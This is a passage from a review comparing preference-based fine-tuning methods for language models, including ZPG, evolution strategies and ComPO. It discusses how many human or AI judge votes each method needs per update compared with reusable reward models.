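| Qiu and colleagues | All parameters | Automatic score | Yes | 8 billion |
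| Huang and Galatolo | A subspace | DPO loss | Yes | 1.5 billion |
| GRPO with a pairwise judge | Answers | AI judge | No | 8 billion |

Among these methods, all those that perturb a large model's parameters have an objective that a computer can calculate. When only a judge can tell which option is better, the successful large-scale method compares answers and updates the parameters by backpropagation, as ordinary preference training does.

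### The cost in labels

Reward models still have the advantage when human labels are scarce. In ZPG, each vote helps measure the slope in one direction at one point, and the learner discards it after the step. A single update on the grid used a million votes, 100 times the number of labels that Pukdee and colleagues used to train a reward model (section 7). Once trained, a reward model can be reused at every step. The grid experiment did not test this advantage, because every method received the same number of votes between updates.

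Evolution strategies would have a similar problem with human judges. According to Sarkar and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind collected hundreds of answers from each variant. With 30 variants, people would have to judge thousands of answers for every update. ComPO avoids this by reusing labels, and 100 were enough for the results above. But at the reported speed, 100 steps with Mistral-7B take nearly four hours on 30 graphics processors.

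Zhang and Ying acknowledge that their method may need too many votes to be practical. They suggest replacing people with AI judges, or carrying part of each step over into the next so that old votes still count. A smaller panel may also be enough. In a second experiment on the grid, with a different link function, cutting the panel from 1,000 voters to 100 lowered ZPG's average reward only from 2.13 to 2.02.
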